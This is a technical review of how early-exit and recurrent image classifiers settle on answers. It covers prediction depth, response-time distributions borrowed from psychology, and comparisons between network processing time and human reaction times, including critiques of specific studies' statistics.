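Baldock and colleagues measured prediction depth in three kinds of network on four sets of small images, and the results agree with common sense. In ResNet18, average depth increased from pictures of clothing to house numbers, then CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100. Depth was low for typical images and high for confusing or mislabelled ones. The networks were more likely to classify images with low depths correctly, and they learned those images earlier in training.

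Depths were similar in networks trained from different random starting points, but late answers varied more between networks. Baldock and colleagues trained 25 copies of a network and found that an image's prediction depth in one copy predicted how far the other 24 agreed on its class. Nearly all the copies agreed on images with low depths, while the answer for images with high depths often depended on the training run. A claim that an image answered late needed a particular feature may therefore hold for only one copy of the network. This seriously limits experiments like those on MSDNet, which tested a single trained network.

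Prediction depth measures where in the network similar images group together, not the complexity of the features that group them. Like exit depth, it also depends on training. In one experiment, Baldock and colleagues used a training method that did not reward large gaps between the scores of different classes. The average gap between the two highest scores was 0.0002, compared with 16 after standard training, and the network separated the classes only in its last layers. They also changed the optimiser, so they could not say exactly what caused this. They expect their findings to apply to larger networks and other tasks, but they tested only fairly small image classifiers.

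Comparing prediction depths with response times for the same network and images would directly test how well response times indicate the layer at which the network reaches its answer.

### Blurred, rare and unfamiliar images

Even when an answer really does form in the late layers, there are several possible reasons. Baldock and colleagues trained 250 copies of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and each time held back a random tenth of the images. Every image was therefore in the training set for most copies and absent for the others, which allowed them to compare its prediction depth in the two situations. For the class "bird", the extreme cases were:

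| Depth when absent from training | Depth when in training | Typical pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | small garden birds |
| Low | High | birds flying against a blue sky, which look like aeroplanes |
| High | Low | ostriches |
| High | High | unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

A network settles late on an unclear photograph because the image has less usable information than a sharp one and no class fits well, not because its features are more complex. It may also settle late on a rare kind of bird with simple, distinctive features, because it has hardly seen them. An experimenter who measured only depth could not tell these two cases apart.

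The ostrich photographs are the strongest evidence that a late answer doesn't necessarily mean complex features were needed. Each photograph was identical in every run, so the complexity of its contents can't explain why the network settled late when the photograph was new and early when it was familiar. The pattern was reversed for birds in flight. The network quickly mistook them for aeroplanes when they were new, but settled late after it had been trained to call them birds.

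Baldock and colleagues also picked out the 100 images that were most like the ostriches in this respect. The full network classified only 25 per cent of them correctly, but the nearest-neighbour answers at the fourth layer they examined were 98 per cent correct. Early features were therefore sufficient for nearly all of these images. Baldock and colleagues used the correct labels to select these extreme cases, so the figures don't show how common such images are.

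Familiarity made a large difference to depth mainly for images that most copies of the network got wrong. When most copies classified an image correctly, its depth was usually similar whether or not it had been in the training set. An experimenter can therefore reduce the problem by studying images that networks reliably classify correctly, although this excludes many of the hard images that such experiments are about.

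In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out whether a particular input was in a network's training set. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks*, found that knowing which exit an image took made these guesses more accurate. For one network trained on CIFAR-100, the success rate rose from 68 to 77 per cent, where chance is 50. They also showed that an attacker can identify the exit with almost 100 per cent accuracy by sorting response times into clusters.

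This means that exit depth carries information about whether the network was trained on an image, as well as anything it reveals about features. It doesn't prove that training images leave earlier, because the exit could also help an attacker interpret the other information. For example, a confidence of 0.9 may mean something different at exit 1 than at exit 5. Outsiders usually don't know what was in a commercial model's training set. As a defence, Li and colleagues suggest delaying answers, which would also make response times less useful to an experimenter.

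Familiarity is a matter of degree, so it could also affect the comparison between ImageNet and ObjectNet, although neither set of test pictures was meant for training. Someone can also alter an input to make the network take longer to reach the same answer.

### Testing one claim with several controls

To link response times to features, Taylor and colleagues rely on tight control over how the images vary. This is reasonable, but it doesn't control the threshold, the calibration or the training set, each of which needs its own control.

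Suppose an experimenter claims that a classifier with five exits recognises most leopards by their spots, a simple feature, and needs later layers to recognise a leopard without spots by the shape of its body. The experimenter has an artist make two edited versions of each of 400 leopard photographs, a plain version with the spots painted over and a repainted version with the spots painted over and then painted back. The animal, pose and background are the same in all three versions. SCEGRAM's photographs with the object removed served a similar purpose.

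The controls would be:

| Control | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| Three versions of the same photograph | The two sets differ in pose, lighting or background |
| Repainted spots | Editing makes any picture harder |
| Matched accuracy and confidence at the last exit | Plain leopards are simply harder to identify at any depth |
| Leaving out similar classes | The scores are split between leopard and puma |
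| Several thresholds, with each exit calibrated separately | The delay depends on one setting or on underconfident early exits |
| Retraining with plain leopards | The network has rarely seen a leopard without spots |
| Removing body shape from inside the network | The late answer did not use body shape |

To match the images, the experimenter should keep only the photographs for which the last exit outputs "leopard" with about the same confidence for the repainted and plain versions, and check that error rates are also similar at the exits the images take. The experimenter should not also match the confidences at the early exits, because the delay consists of differences in those confidences and matching them would remove the effect under study.

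It is easy to test whether a similar class caused the delay, because the experimenter can remove that class after the fact and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose exit 2 gives an image of a plain leopard probabilities of 0.60 for leopard, 0.35 for puma and 0.05 for everything else. With a threshold of 0.9, the image continues past this exit. Without puma, the confidence is 0.60 / 0.65 = 0.92 and the image stops. If removing puma eliminates most of the delay, the early features were good enough to distinguish a leopard from everything except a puma. Telling those two apart might still require body shape, but that is a much narrower claim than saying that recognising a leopard requires it.

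For retraining, the experimenter adds enough plain and repainted leopards to the training set to make both familiar, then trains several copies of the network from different starting points. The average exit numbers might be:

| | Original training | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Repainted spots | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Plain coat | 3.4 | 2.4 |

These figures are invented. Before retraining, images of plain leopards leave the network 1.6 exits later than untouched images, and images with repainted spots leave 0.3 exits later. The editing therefore accounts for 0.3 of the delay, leaving 1.3. After retraining, plain leopards leave only 0.5 exits later than repainted ones, so unfamiliarity probably caused most of the 1.3-exit delay. Body shape can account for at most the remaining 0.5.

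The experimenter has to look at which group changed, as well as whether the difference disappeared. The difference would also have disappeared if the retrained network had taken 3.4 exits for both plain and spotted leopards. In that case, the network might have stopped relying on spots and begun to use body shape for every leopard, which would fit the claim that shape needs late layers. Retraining can also change the confidences at the early exits, which makes MSDNet's self-distilled version hard to interpret. The calibration therefore has to be repeated for each new network.

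The last control requires access to the layers. The experimenter first finds a direction in a late layer's activity that tracks body shape, for example by training a simple classifier to predict the shape from the activity. If v is this direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the layer's activity for one image, the experimenter replaces h with

h − (h · v) v

which removes the part of the activity that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. If the claim is right, the network should then fail on many plain leopards but still recognise most spotted ones. Removing a random direction of similar strength should do much less damage. In a network with dense connections, the experimenter has to remove the direction wherever it enters the later layers, because the same information can arrive by another route.

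Even a successful removal shows only that the late answer used body shape. The network may have computed the shape by layer 10 and needed the later layers for something else. To check this, the experimenter can train the same kind of simple classifier on the activity at layer 10. If it predicts body shape as well at layer 10 as at layer 31, the time needed to compute shape does not explain why the plain leopards left late.

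## What the shape of a response-time distribution can identify

An early-exit network's mean exit is 3 if every image in a set leaves at exit 3, but also if half the images leave at exit 1 and half at exit 5. An experimenter can tell these cases apart by plotting all the times.

Psychologists moved from analyzing mean response times to analyzing whole distributions for the same reason. Only some of their methods work on networks, because the variation in a network's response times has a different source than the variation in a person's.

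### Fast, slow and wrong answers in people

When people make the same simple choice hundreds of times, most of their response times are fairly close together and a few are much longer. The distribution is right-skewed, with a steep rise on the fast side and a long tail on the slow side. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, summarise it with five quantiles, the times below which 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the responses fall.

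In one of their experiments, 15 students judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. Between 5 and 50 per cent of the dots moved together, and the rest moved at random. From the easiest condition to the hardest, accuracy fell from 94 to 58 per cent and the mean reaction time rose from about 550 to about 660 milliseconds. Most of that rise came from the slow responses. The 10 per cent quantile increased by less than 40 milliseconds, while the slower quantiles increased by as much as 300 milliseconds.

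The mean response time alone can't show whether the evidence was weaker or the person was more cautious, but the diffusion model predicts that these change the distribution differently. Weaker evidence should increase the 90 per cent quantile about four times as much as the 10 per cent quantile. Greater caution, which the model represents as boundaries that are further apart, should increase it only about twice as much. For example, if the 90 per cent quantile rises by 200 milliseconds and the 10 per cent quantile rises by 50, the evidence was probably weaker. If the 10 per cent quantile rises by 100 instead, the person was probably more cautious.

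Another test is how long errors take. The basic diffusion model predicts that wrong answers take as long as right ones, but Heathcote and Matzke (2022) point out that this prediction is incorrect. Errors are typically slower than correct answers when a task is hard or the instructions stress accuracy, and faster when it is easy or the instructions stress speed. Ratcliff attributes slow errors to variation in the strength of the evidence from trial to trial. Suppose half the trials have strong evidence, take 400 milliseconds and produce 5 per cent errors, while the other half have weak evidence, take 600 milliseconds and produce 20 per cent errors. Within each half, errors are as fast as correct answers. But four fifths of the errors come from the weak-evidence half, so overall errors average 560 milliseconds and correct answers 491.

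The starting point also varies in the model, which explains fast errors. A process that starts near the wrong boundary is more likely to end there, and it arrives sooner because it has less distance to cover.

Accuracy can also change with response time within one condition. In the flanker task, a person responds to the symbol in the middle of a row and ignores its neighbours, which sometimes indicate the opposite response. *A Normative Theory of Decision Making from Multiple Stimuli* (2026) simulates this task and calculates accuracy separately for fast and slow answers. When the neighbours conflict with the middle symbol, the model's fastest answers are less accurate than chance. This pattern, which overall accuracy would hide, suggests that the neighbours dominate the evidence at first.

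### Curves and theories

A common way to summarise reaction times is to fit a standard curve to them. The ex-Gaussian is the distribution of the sum of two random times. One comes from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the other from an exponential distribution with mean τ. The sum has

mean = μ + τ

variance = σ² + τ²

Roughly, μ and σ describe the fast edge of the distribution and τ describes the slow tail. If σ is 40 milliseconds, then μ = 400 with τ = 100 and μ = 300 with τ = 200 both give a mean of 500 milliseconds. The standard deviations, however, are 108 and 204 milliseconds.

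The ex-Gaussian fits human data very well, but researchers have disagreed about which mental process each of its two parts reflects. McGill assigned the time for making the movement to the exponential part. In 1965 Hohle proposed that the movement time was the Gaussian part, and that the exponential part was the time for perceiving and deciding.

Matzke (2014), in *Bayesian explorations in mathematical psychology*, reprints a 2009 paper in which she and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers tested such interpretations. They generated artificial reaction times from the diffusion model, changing one parameter at a time in 1,000 steps, with 10,000 responses at each step. They then fitted the ex-Gaussian to the correct responses. The main effects were:

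| Change in the diffusion model | Main effect on the ex-Gaussian |
|---|---|
| Weaker evidence | τ rises |
| Boundaries further apart | μ and τ rise |
| Start closer to the correct boundary | μ falls |
| More time for encoding and movement | μ rises |

A longer tail could therefore mean weaker evidence or more caution. A related curve, the shifted Wald, has a parameter that is supposed to measure caution, but its fitted value fell when the simulated decisions became more cautious. Matzke and Wagenmakers also reviewed 54 applications of the ex-Gaussian. In that review, word frequency changed μ in 16 of 18 cases and τ in 12, although it should affect the decision rather than the movement. They advise researchers not to interpret changes in these parameters as changes in cognitive processes.

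The simulations assume that the diffusion model describes decisions correctly, which is open to dispute. But one plausible model is enough to show that the interpretation isn't the only possible one.

A diffusion-model fit starts with a theory of the decision instead of a convenient curve. Ratcliff and McKoon's preferred method adjusts the model's parameters until the share of responses it predicts between successive response-time quantiles matches the observed share as closely as possible. The fit can also address Donders's question of how long an added stage takes. If the model can match two tasks only by allowing more time for encoding and movement in one of them, the difference in that time estimates the added stage's duration. Ratcliff and McKoon recommend the model only for single-stage, two-choice decisions that take less than about 1 to 1.5 seconds on average.

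Reaction times can also contradict the standard model. In a dot-motion experiment by Roitman and Shadlen, the distribution of monkeys' reaction times was almost symmetrical, which the model can't produce. Ditterich explained the shape with a different model, in which evidence accumulates faster as time passes.

### Five exits and five times

An early-exit network with five exits has only five possible processing times on a given machine, so a histogram of its measured times would consist of five spikes, blurred by noise from the clock or the server. An ex-Gaussian fit to these times would not separate the gaps between exits from the server's delays.

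Quantiles can mislead as well. Suppose 52 per cent of the images in one set and 48 per cent in another leave at exit 1, and the rest leave at exit 5. If each block takes 4 milliseconds, the medians are 4 and 20 milliseconds, although the sets are almost the same and their means differ by only 0.64 milliseconds. Reporting the share of images at each exit avoids this problem.

A person's reaction time varies even when the stimulus is the same, and researchers fit the diffusion model to that variation to infer how the decision works. An early-exit network with a fixed threshold normally takes the same exit each time it receives the same image. The shape of its response-time distribution therefore depends on which images the experimenter chose, and adding some hard ones is enough to create a long tail.

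The same sorting of images complicates any plot of accuracy against time. Suppose 60 per cent of images leave at exit 1, where 98 per cent of the answers are right, and the others leave at exit 5, where 70 per cent are right. The extra layers could have helped even though accuracy is lower at exit 5, because exit 1 might have classified only half of those later images correctly. Errors collect at the last exit because the network has to answer there, however low its confidence. Ratcliff's explanation of slow errors also depends on a mixture of easy and hard cases, but the network can produce this pattern without random noise.

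The number of exits also limits how much one answer's timing can reveal. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely outcomes. The average information in an image's exit is the entropy of the shares of images leaving at each exit, calculated with the formula BranchyNet applies to softmax values but with logarithms to base 2. With five exits, the maximum is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, which the network reaches only if it uses all five equally often. In the BranchyNet experiments, the ResNet's three exits carried about 1.4 bits out of a possible 1.6. LeNet sent 94 per cent of its images to one exit, so its two exits carried about 0.3 bits out of a possible 1.

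Identifying one of 1,000 equally likely classes takes about 10 bits, and the exit carries at most 2.3, so the exit alone isn't enough. Running the same image again doesn't help, because it takes the same exit. Measured times can carry more than 2.3 bits if they also include hardware effects, such as the varying speed of max pooling, but the extra information isn't about depth.

PonderNet is an exception to much of this because it draws its stopping step at random. Its response times vary even when the input stays the same, and their distribution can be used to estimate the network's hazard function, which is the probability of stopping at each step once a run has reached it. Suppose that in 1,000 runs of one input, 100 stop at step 1, 450 at step 2 and 360 at step 3. Of the 900 runs that reached step 2, half stopped there, and of the 450 that reached step 3, 80 per cent did. The estimated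 stopping probabilities for the three steps are therefore 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. If the stopping probability were the same at every step, the distribution would have a long right tail even if the network accumulated no evidence, so right skew alone is weak evidence for accumulation.

### What timing adds to the confidences

Without noise, the exit an image takes determines an early-exit network's response time, and the confidences and the threshold determine the exit. A researcher who has the confidences and the threshold can therefore work out the exit without timing the network. Timing it would show how fast the machine is, but would add nothing about how the network decided. Taylor and colleagues could do this because their program saved the confidence at every exit.

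The response time does provide information to someone who doesn't have the confidences, but only as inequalities on them. If the threshold is 0.9 and the network answers at exit 3, the confidence was below 0.9 at the first two exits and at least 0.9 at the third. An image with confidences of 0.89, 0.89 and 0.91 therefore takes as long as one with 0.10, 0.10 and 0.99.

An experimenter who can change the threshold learns more. As the threshold rises, an image's exit number stays the same or increases. With 100 thresholds and five exits, about 4.6 million different sequences of exit numbers are possible, which raises the limit from 2.3 bits to about 22 bits. But the sequence only gives the highest confidence reached up to each of the first four exits, to within a hundredth. An experimenter with access to the confidences could read these values from a single run.

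### Effects that add in confidence but not in time

The threshold also causes problems for Sternberg's additive-factors method, which infers separate stages when the effects of two factors on reaction time add up. Suppose a network's confidence in its preferred answer is 0.2 times the exit number, so it rises from 0.2 at exit 1 to 1.0 at exit 5. Blurring the image lowers the confidence by 0.1 at every exit, and so does changing the background. Doing both lowers it by 0.2, so the effects on confidence are exactly additive.

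The exits at which the network stops are:

| | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 3 | 3 |
| Blurred | 4 | 3 |
| New background | 4 | 3 |
| Both changes | 4 | 4 |

With a threshold of 0.6, each change alone delays the answer by one exit, and both together also delay it by one exit, because the confidence at exit 4 is still exactly 0.6. An experimenter who followed Sternberg would find that the factors interact and infer that they affect the same stage. With a threshold of 0.5, neither change has an effect alone, but together they delay the answer by one exit. The factors interact again, but in the opposite direction, although the network and the images are the same.

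The method assumes a factor can make a stage last longer. In this network, every block takes the same time on every image, and a factor can only change whether another block runs.

In the example, the effects add when times are averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. At 4 milliseconds a block, the mean time is 12 milliseconds for the original image, 13.6 with either change alone and 15.2 with both. The effects also add at a single threshold if the experimenter averages over many images whose confidences are evenly spread. But real confidences may bunch together, and no image can stop before the first exit or after the last.

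Even then, additive times would show only that the effects on confidence were additive. The softmax that produces the confidence isn't linear either. If the score for leopard is 3 points higher than the score for the only other option, the confidence in leopard is 0.95. Reducing that difference by 1 point lowers the confidence by 0.07, and reducing it by 2 points lowers the confidence by 0.22. Two factors could therefore have independent effects on the scores and still interact in both confidence and time.

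### Different mechanisms with identical times

Psychologists found a deeper problem when they tried to decide whether people search a memorised list one item at a time (serially) or compare all the items at once (in parallel). A parallel search with limited capacity can take 40 milliseconds longer for every additional item, even though a serial search seems the obvious explanation for that pattern.

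Suppose each serial comparison takes a random time from an exponential distribution with a mean of 40 milliseconds. Three comparisons take 120 milliseconds on average. In the parallel version, all three start together and share a fixed capacity. The first finishes after an average of 40 milliseconds. The other two then share the freed capacity, so the second finishes an average of 40 milliseconds later, and the third an average of 40 milliseconds after that. The average total is again 120 milliseconds, and the entire distribution of total times is the same, so measuring them more precisely wouldn't help distinguish the two versions.

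Townsend (1990) argues in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* that many experiments that claimed to settle whether processing is serial or parallel used methods too weak to do so, but that better methods can distinguish the two. Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011) argue in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models* that researchers must also consider when the search stops, whether the comparisons affect one another and how capacity changes with the number of items. Many earlier studies confused these properties with the difference between serial and parallel processing.

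The same ambiguity can arise with a classifier. Suppose a server sends each picture to five separate networks at once, which take 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 milliseconds. It returns the first answer whose confidence reaches the threshold, or the slowest network's answer if none does. An early-exit network whose five exits have the same timings and confidences would give the same response times for every image at every threshold. But the early-exit network builds each answer on the layers before it, while the server's five networks compute theirs independently.

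### Models that can fit any data

Some models are so flexible that a good fit provides no evidence for them. The diffusion model and the linear ballistic accumulator both let the rate at which evidence grows vary from trial to trial. In the latter, the evidence for each possible answer grows in a straight line, without noise, and the answer whose evidence reaches the threshold first is chosen. Jones and Dzhafarov (2014) proved in *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time* that if the variation in growth rate can take any form, both models can match any pattern of answers and reaction times exactly.

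Suppose there is only one possible answer and the threshold is 100. If half the responses take 400 milliseconds and the other half take 800, a growth rate of 0.25 per millisecond on half the trials and 0.125 on the rest reproduces those times. Any other set of times can be matched the same way, because a suitable growth rate exists for each one. Jones and Dzhafarov concluded that the models' predictions come from assumptions about the shape of the variation in growth rate, such as a normal distribution, and that researchers had treated these assumptions as technical details.

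Two published comments disagreed. *The falsifiability of actual decision-making models* (2014) calls the mathematical result unsurprising and notes that nobody had proposed such an unlimited model in more than half a century of research. It also rejects the claim that existing models owe their success to assumptions about distributions. Smith, Ratcliff and McKoon (2014), in *The Diffusion Model Is Not a Deterministic Growth Model*, objected to treating the diffusion model as growth without noise. The proof does require that the noise within each decision can be made arbitrarily small. Jones and Dzhafarov defended their position in *Analyzability, Ad Hoc Restrictions, and Excessive Flexibility of Evidence-Accumulation Models*.

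Jones (2021), in *Flexibility of Evidence-Accumulation Models under Practical Constraints*, later accepted several restrictions, including a minimum amount of noise and a single-peaked distribution of growth rates. In simulations based on real data, a diffusion model without a variable starting point could still closely match one with it. This weakens the standard explanation of fast errors, which is that the starting point varies, because a different distribution of growth rates could produce them too.

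The critics are right that the models people use can fail, as the monkeys' symmetrical distribution shows. But a model that passes such tests may still be wrong about the mechanism. Some conclusions depend less on the choice of model. In *Diffusion versus linear ballistic accumulation*, Donkin, Brown and colleagues (2010) found in simulations that the two models lead to the same conclusions about changes in how fast evidence accumulates and in how long encoding and movement take.

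The claim that a network computes until its confidence reaches a threshold has the same weakness if the only evidence is response times at one threshold, because some sequence of confidences could explain any exit an image takes. Changing the threshold makes the claim testable, since under this rule a higher threshold can never make an image exit earlier. If an image does exit earlier, the system must be using some other rule.

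### Knowing and altering the network

A distribution is much more informative to someone who knows how long each exit takes. If a network has only two exits, at 4 and 20 milliseconds, a mean of 10.4 milliseconds implies that 40 per cent of the images took the later one. With five exits there are four independent shares to find, and the mean gives only one equation. The full distribution is enough to find all four if the noise is small compared with the gaps between exits, or if there are enough images to average it out.

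Researchers who study people can partly separate the stages of a decision by recording brain activity. In *Decision-making components and times revealed by the single-trial electroencephalogram*, Weindel, Borst and van Maanen divided the reaction time into intervals between electrical events in the brain. Participants compared the contrast of two patterns. When the researchers raised the overall contrast but kept the difference constant, the interval for taking in the patterns became shorter and the interval for deciding became longer. The total reaction time combines these opposite effects. Unlike the number of blocks in a network, the number of events depended on the analysis. Weindel and colleagues found three when they assumed that each event lasted 50 milliseconds and five when they assumed 25, although their main conclusions stayed the same.

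An experimenter who can alter the network can also separate systems whose normal response times are identical. Consider again the early-exit network and the server that runs five networks at once. The experimenter adds a pause of 1 millisecond to the end of the early-exit network's second block, just before its exit classifier, and the same pause to the server's second network. The times in milliseconds become:

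| Answer from | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-exit network | 4 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 21 |
| Five networks at once | 4 | 9 | 12 | 16 | 20 |

In the early-exit network, the pause delays every later answer because the later blocks cannot start until the second one finishes. In the other system, it delays only the answers from the second network. The pause does not change any weights or confidences, so it satisfies the assumption of pure insertion, which Donders could not check in people. A user who can only send pictures and time the answers cannot add the pause, and could not tell the two systems apart.

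## Whether network processing time tracks human reaction time

So far, this report has treated a network's response time as evidence about the network itself. Some researchers have instead asked whether the time, layers or steps a network needs for an input predict how long people take to respond to the same input. A network's response times could predict human ones without showing how the network decides, and vice versa.

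A network's processing time can be good evidence about the network without tracking human reaction time. Baldock and colleagues' networks settled on an answer for the same ostrich photographs at a late or early layer, depending on their training. Both depths are facts about the networks, but retraining a network doesn't change people's reaction times to ostriches, so at most one of the two depths can match them.

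A measure can also predict human reaction times without being evidence about any process. The number of letters in a word predicts how long people take to read it, but counting letters is a different process from reading. A network measure might work the same way. If blurring a photograph lowers a network's confidence and also makes people hesitate, the network's times and people's times will rise together even if the network and the brain have no step in common.

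Most researchers who make this comparison want a model of human vision or reading. Many of them use a measure taken from the network's internal activity rather than its processing time, which is the same for every input.

### Accuracy at a deadline

People who have to answer sooner make more mistakes. To measure this, experimenters train people to respond at a beep, vary the delay before the beep between blocks of trials, and plot accuracy against time. *Anytime Prediction as a Model of Human Reaction Time* (Kumbhar, Sizikova and colleagues, 2020) did this with five people, who sorted small grey photographs into ten classes at deadlines between 200 and 1,000 milliseconds. It compared their accuracy with that of an MSDNet at each of its seven exits, concluded that the two curves were very similar, and called early exits a promising model of human reaction time.

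The similarity depended heavily on how they lined up the curves. Because they measured the network's effort in arithmetic operations, they needed a conversion, and chose

F = (11/600)(T − 400)

where F is millions of operations and T is milliseconds. They set both the scale and the 400-millisecond offset by eye, to make the curves match. The network's first exit needs 3.56 million operations and its last 12.21 million, which the formula converts to about 594 and 1,066 milliseconds. Only three of the five human deadlines fall in that range.

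The network was also far better than people at recognizing noisy pictures, so Kumbhar and colleagues gave it much noisier ones. They had also modified MSDNet to make its first exits less accurate. With this much freedom to adjust the network and its inputs, many pairs of rising curves would match. The human curves in the comparison came from only one of the five participants, the one who knew the purpose of the experiment.

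*SATBench* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2022), a much larger study by the same four researchers and two others, did not reproduce the match. It tested 193 people on photographs of 16 kinds of object, with beeps marking five response deadlines between 500 and 1,500 milliseconds, and kept the 148 people who mostly responded on time. Human accuracy rose gradually with time, from near chance to about 75 per cent. MSDNet was nearly as accurate at its first exit as at its last, and it was among the networks that fitted the human curves worst. This time the researchers matched the network's five exits directly to the five deadlines, without adjusting a scale by eye.

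A recurrent network from *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy in biological vision*, by Spoerer and colleagues (2020), was also a poor fit. They had compared it with people on a simpler task, telling animate from inanimate objects. Subramanian and colleagues object that people might learn to tell two categories apart without really classifying the pictures.

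A cascaded network, in which each block passes on partial results before the earlier blocks have finished, fitted the human results best. This doesn't show that the brain works the same way, because a version that ran its blocks strictly one after another also fitted well. Both versions used the same training method, which pulls the answer at each step towards the targets for later steps, so the training may explain the gradual curve better than the cascade does. The human curves were about equally steep at every level of blur and noise, whereas every network's curves varied in steepness.

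An outsider could take these measurements with a clock, but only by controlling how long the network runs. The accuracy curves also do not show whether the same pictures are hard for people and networks. Suppose people recognise photograph A within 500 milliseconds and photograph B only after 1,500, while a network gets B right at its first exit and A only at its last. Accuracy rises from 50 to 100 per cent for both, although they recognise the photographs in opposite orders.

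Comparing individual pictures requires a separate processing time for each one. Spoerer and colleagues' recurrent network can provide this because it can stop as soon as its confidence reaches a threshold. The differences in stopping time could in principle be measured without looking inside the network. The times would be coarse, though, because the usual way of training such networks takes so much memory that they can make only a few steps.

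### Uncertainty added up over time

To get a finer measure, Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues (2023), in *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models*, used a training method that needs less memory and allows 40 steps or more. Their network reports how uncertain it is at every step, and they took the area under this uncertainty curve as its reaction time:

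ξ = ∫ ε(t) dt, from the first step to the last

where ε(t) is the uncertainty at time t. With only four steps, a network whose uncertainty went 0.9, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 would score 1.5, and one whose uncertainty went 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 would score 2.5. The network learned only from correct answers, so any resemblance to human times was not a result of training on them.

In one task, the network classified whether two dots lay on the same object in an outline drawing. Moving the dots to harder positions raised its score in much the same pattern as it slowed people in an earlier experiment. Agreement on individual drawings was much weaker. For drawings where the answer was yes, the score correlated with human reaction time at .31, so it accounted for about 10 per cent of the variance in human times (.31 squared).

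The results were similar on other tasks. For 200 pictures of a ball about to fall through a set of planks, where people guessed which basket it would land in, the correlation was again .31. For sorting scenes into natural and man-made, it was .19, which accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variance.

In mazes, the network stayed uncertain for longer when the path was longer, and earlier studies had found that people take longer too. People also slow down when the path has more junctions, but Goetschalckx and colleagues found no such effect in the network. They suggest that it can explore many paths at once. This mismatch may be the most informative result, because it points to a specific difference between the network and people, which a modest positive correlation cannot do.

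An outsider could not measure the score, because it requires the network's uncertainty at every step. RTNet (Rafiei and colleagues, 2024) and RTify (2024) are further attempts to get human-like response times from networks.

### Ten thousand small photographs

A more recent study made the comparison on a far larger set of images. Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, trained recurrent networks with a price on each resource they used. Each network has up to six layers, takes five steps, and produces an answer at every step. It then mixes the five answers, giving each a weight that depends on the image. The "time used" is the average step under these weights:

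time used = w_1 × 1 + w_2 × 2 + w_3 × 3 + w_4 × 4 + w_5 × 5

With weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, the time used is 1.85 steps. Because later steps add more to the time penalty, the network should rely on them only when they improve the answer enough.

Butkus and colleagues say that time used measures how much the network's answer relies on later processing. It is not a duration, because the network always runs all five steps, so an image with a time used of 1.85 takes as long to process as one with 4. They say that making the network actually stop early would be a natural extension.

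The researchers compared the networks' processing times with human reaction times on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. For each image, they used the median reaction time of the roughly 50 people who had classified it and the mean processing time of 100 trained networks. The rank correlation between the two was .299.

Difficulty could explain this, since hard images might slow people and networks for unrelated reasons. To check, the researchers used a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two measures agree once a third is held constant. If r_nh is the correlation between network time and human time, and d stands for difficulty, the formula is

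(r_nh − r_nd × r_hd) / √((1 − r_nd²)(1 − r_hd²))

They measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about the label. Disagreement had a correlation of .156 with network time and .565 with human time, which gives

(0.299 − 0.156 × 0.565) / √((1 − 0.156²)(1 − 0.565²)) = 0.26

so most of the correlation remained. Even among the 3,565 images on which everyone agreed, it was .213.

This is good evidence that human disagreement doesn't explain the result, but the control removes so little because the network's time hardly follows human disagreement. Controlling for the network's own confidence would be a harder test. If low confidence had a correlation of .6 with network time and .4 with human time, controlling for it would reduce the correlation between the two times from .299 to .08.

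Another difficulty is that most of the median human times lie between one and two seconds, because people had to find the right label among ten around the picture and click on it. That may have taken about a second, much longer than a few more passes through the visual system would take. Among the fastest 60 per cent of images, with medians below 1.5 seconds, the correlation was only .150. Some of this drop occurs because a correlation usually shrinks when the range of times is narrower. But these are the images for which a small vision network is the most plausible model, and it accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variance in their rank.

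The network also takes only slightly longer on images that are harder for the network itself. When Butkus and colleagues covered a fifth of each image, accuracy fell from 87.2 to 67.7 per cent, but the time used rose only from 2.73 to 2.87 steps.

### Solid shapes and the effect of binning

*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) reports a much higher correlation. In its task, people see three pictures, two of which show the same object from different angles, and have to pick the odd one out. VGGT, a network trained on sets of photographs of the same scene from different positions, was about as accurate as the more than 300 people who took part.

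For each trial, the researchers found the "solution layer", the earliest of the network's 24 layers from which it picked the right picture and kept picking it. This measure is similar to prediction depth, except that the settled answer must be correct. Because the network runs all 24 layers on every trial, they had to read the solution layer from inside the network.

The correlation between solution layer and human reaction time was .796, and each additional layer was associated with reaction times about 31 milliseconds longer. The partial correlation controlling for the network's confidence was .159. Because the first correlation comes from binned data, the two are not comparable, and the difference between them does not show that confidence explained most of the relationship.

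Binning means sorting the trials into groups by one measure and replacing each group with its averages. The reported statistics imply that the .796 comes from 19 such points. Averaging cancels much of the variation in human times that has nothing to do with the solution layer, so the points lie closer to a line than the trials do. If r is the correlation for single trials and each of many equal groups contains m trials, the correlation between the group averages is roughly

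r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/m)

For a single-trial correlation of .15, this gives:

| Trials in each group | 1 | 10 | 80 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between averages | .15 | .43 | .81 | .98 |

With large enough groups, almost any real relationship will produce a nearly perfect correlation.

The p-value that Bonnen and colleagues report for the partial correlation implies that it was calculated from about 1,500 data points, or about 80 for each of the 19 groups. With groups of that size, a single-trial correlation of about .15 would be enough to produce a binned correlation close to .796. This calculation is rough because the groups were probably unequal in size, but it suggests that binning accounts for most of the gap between the two figures, so controlling for confidence may have removed very little.

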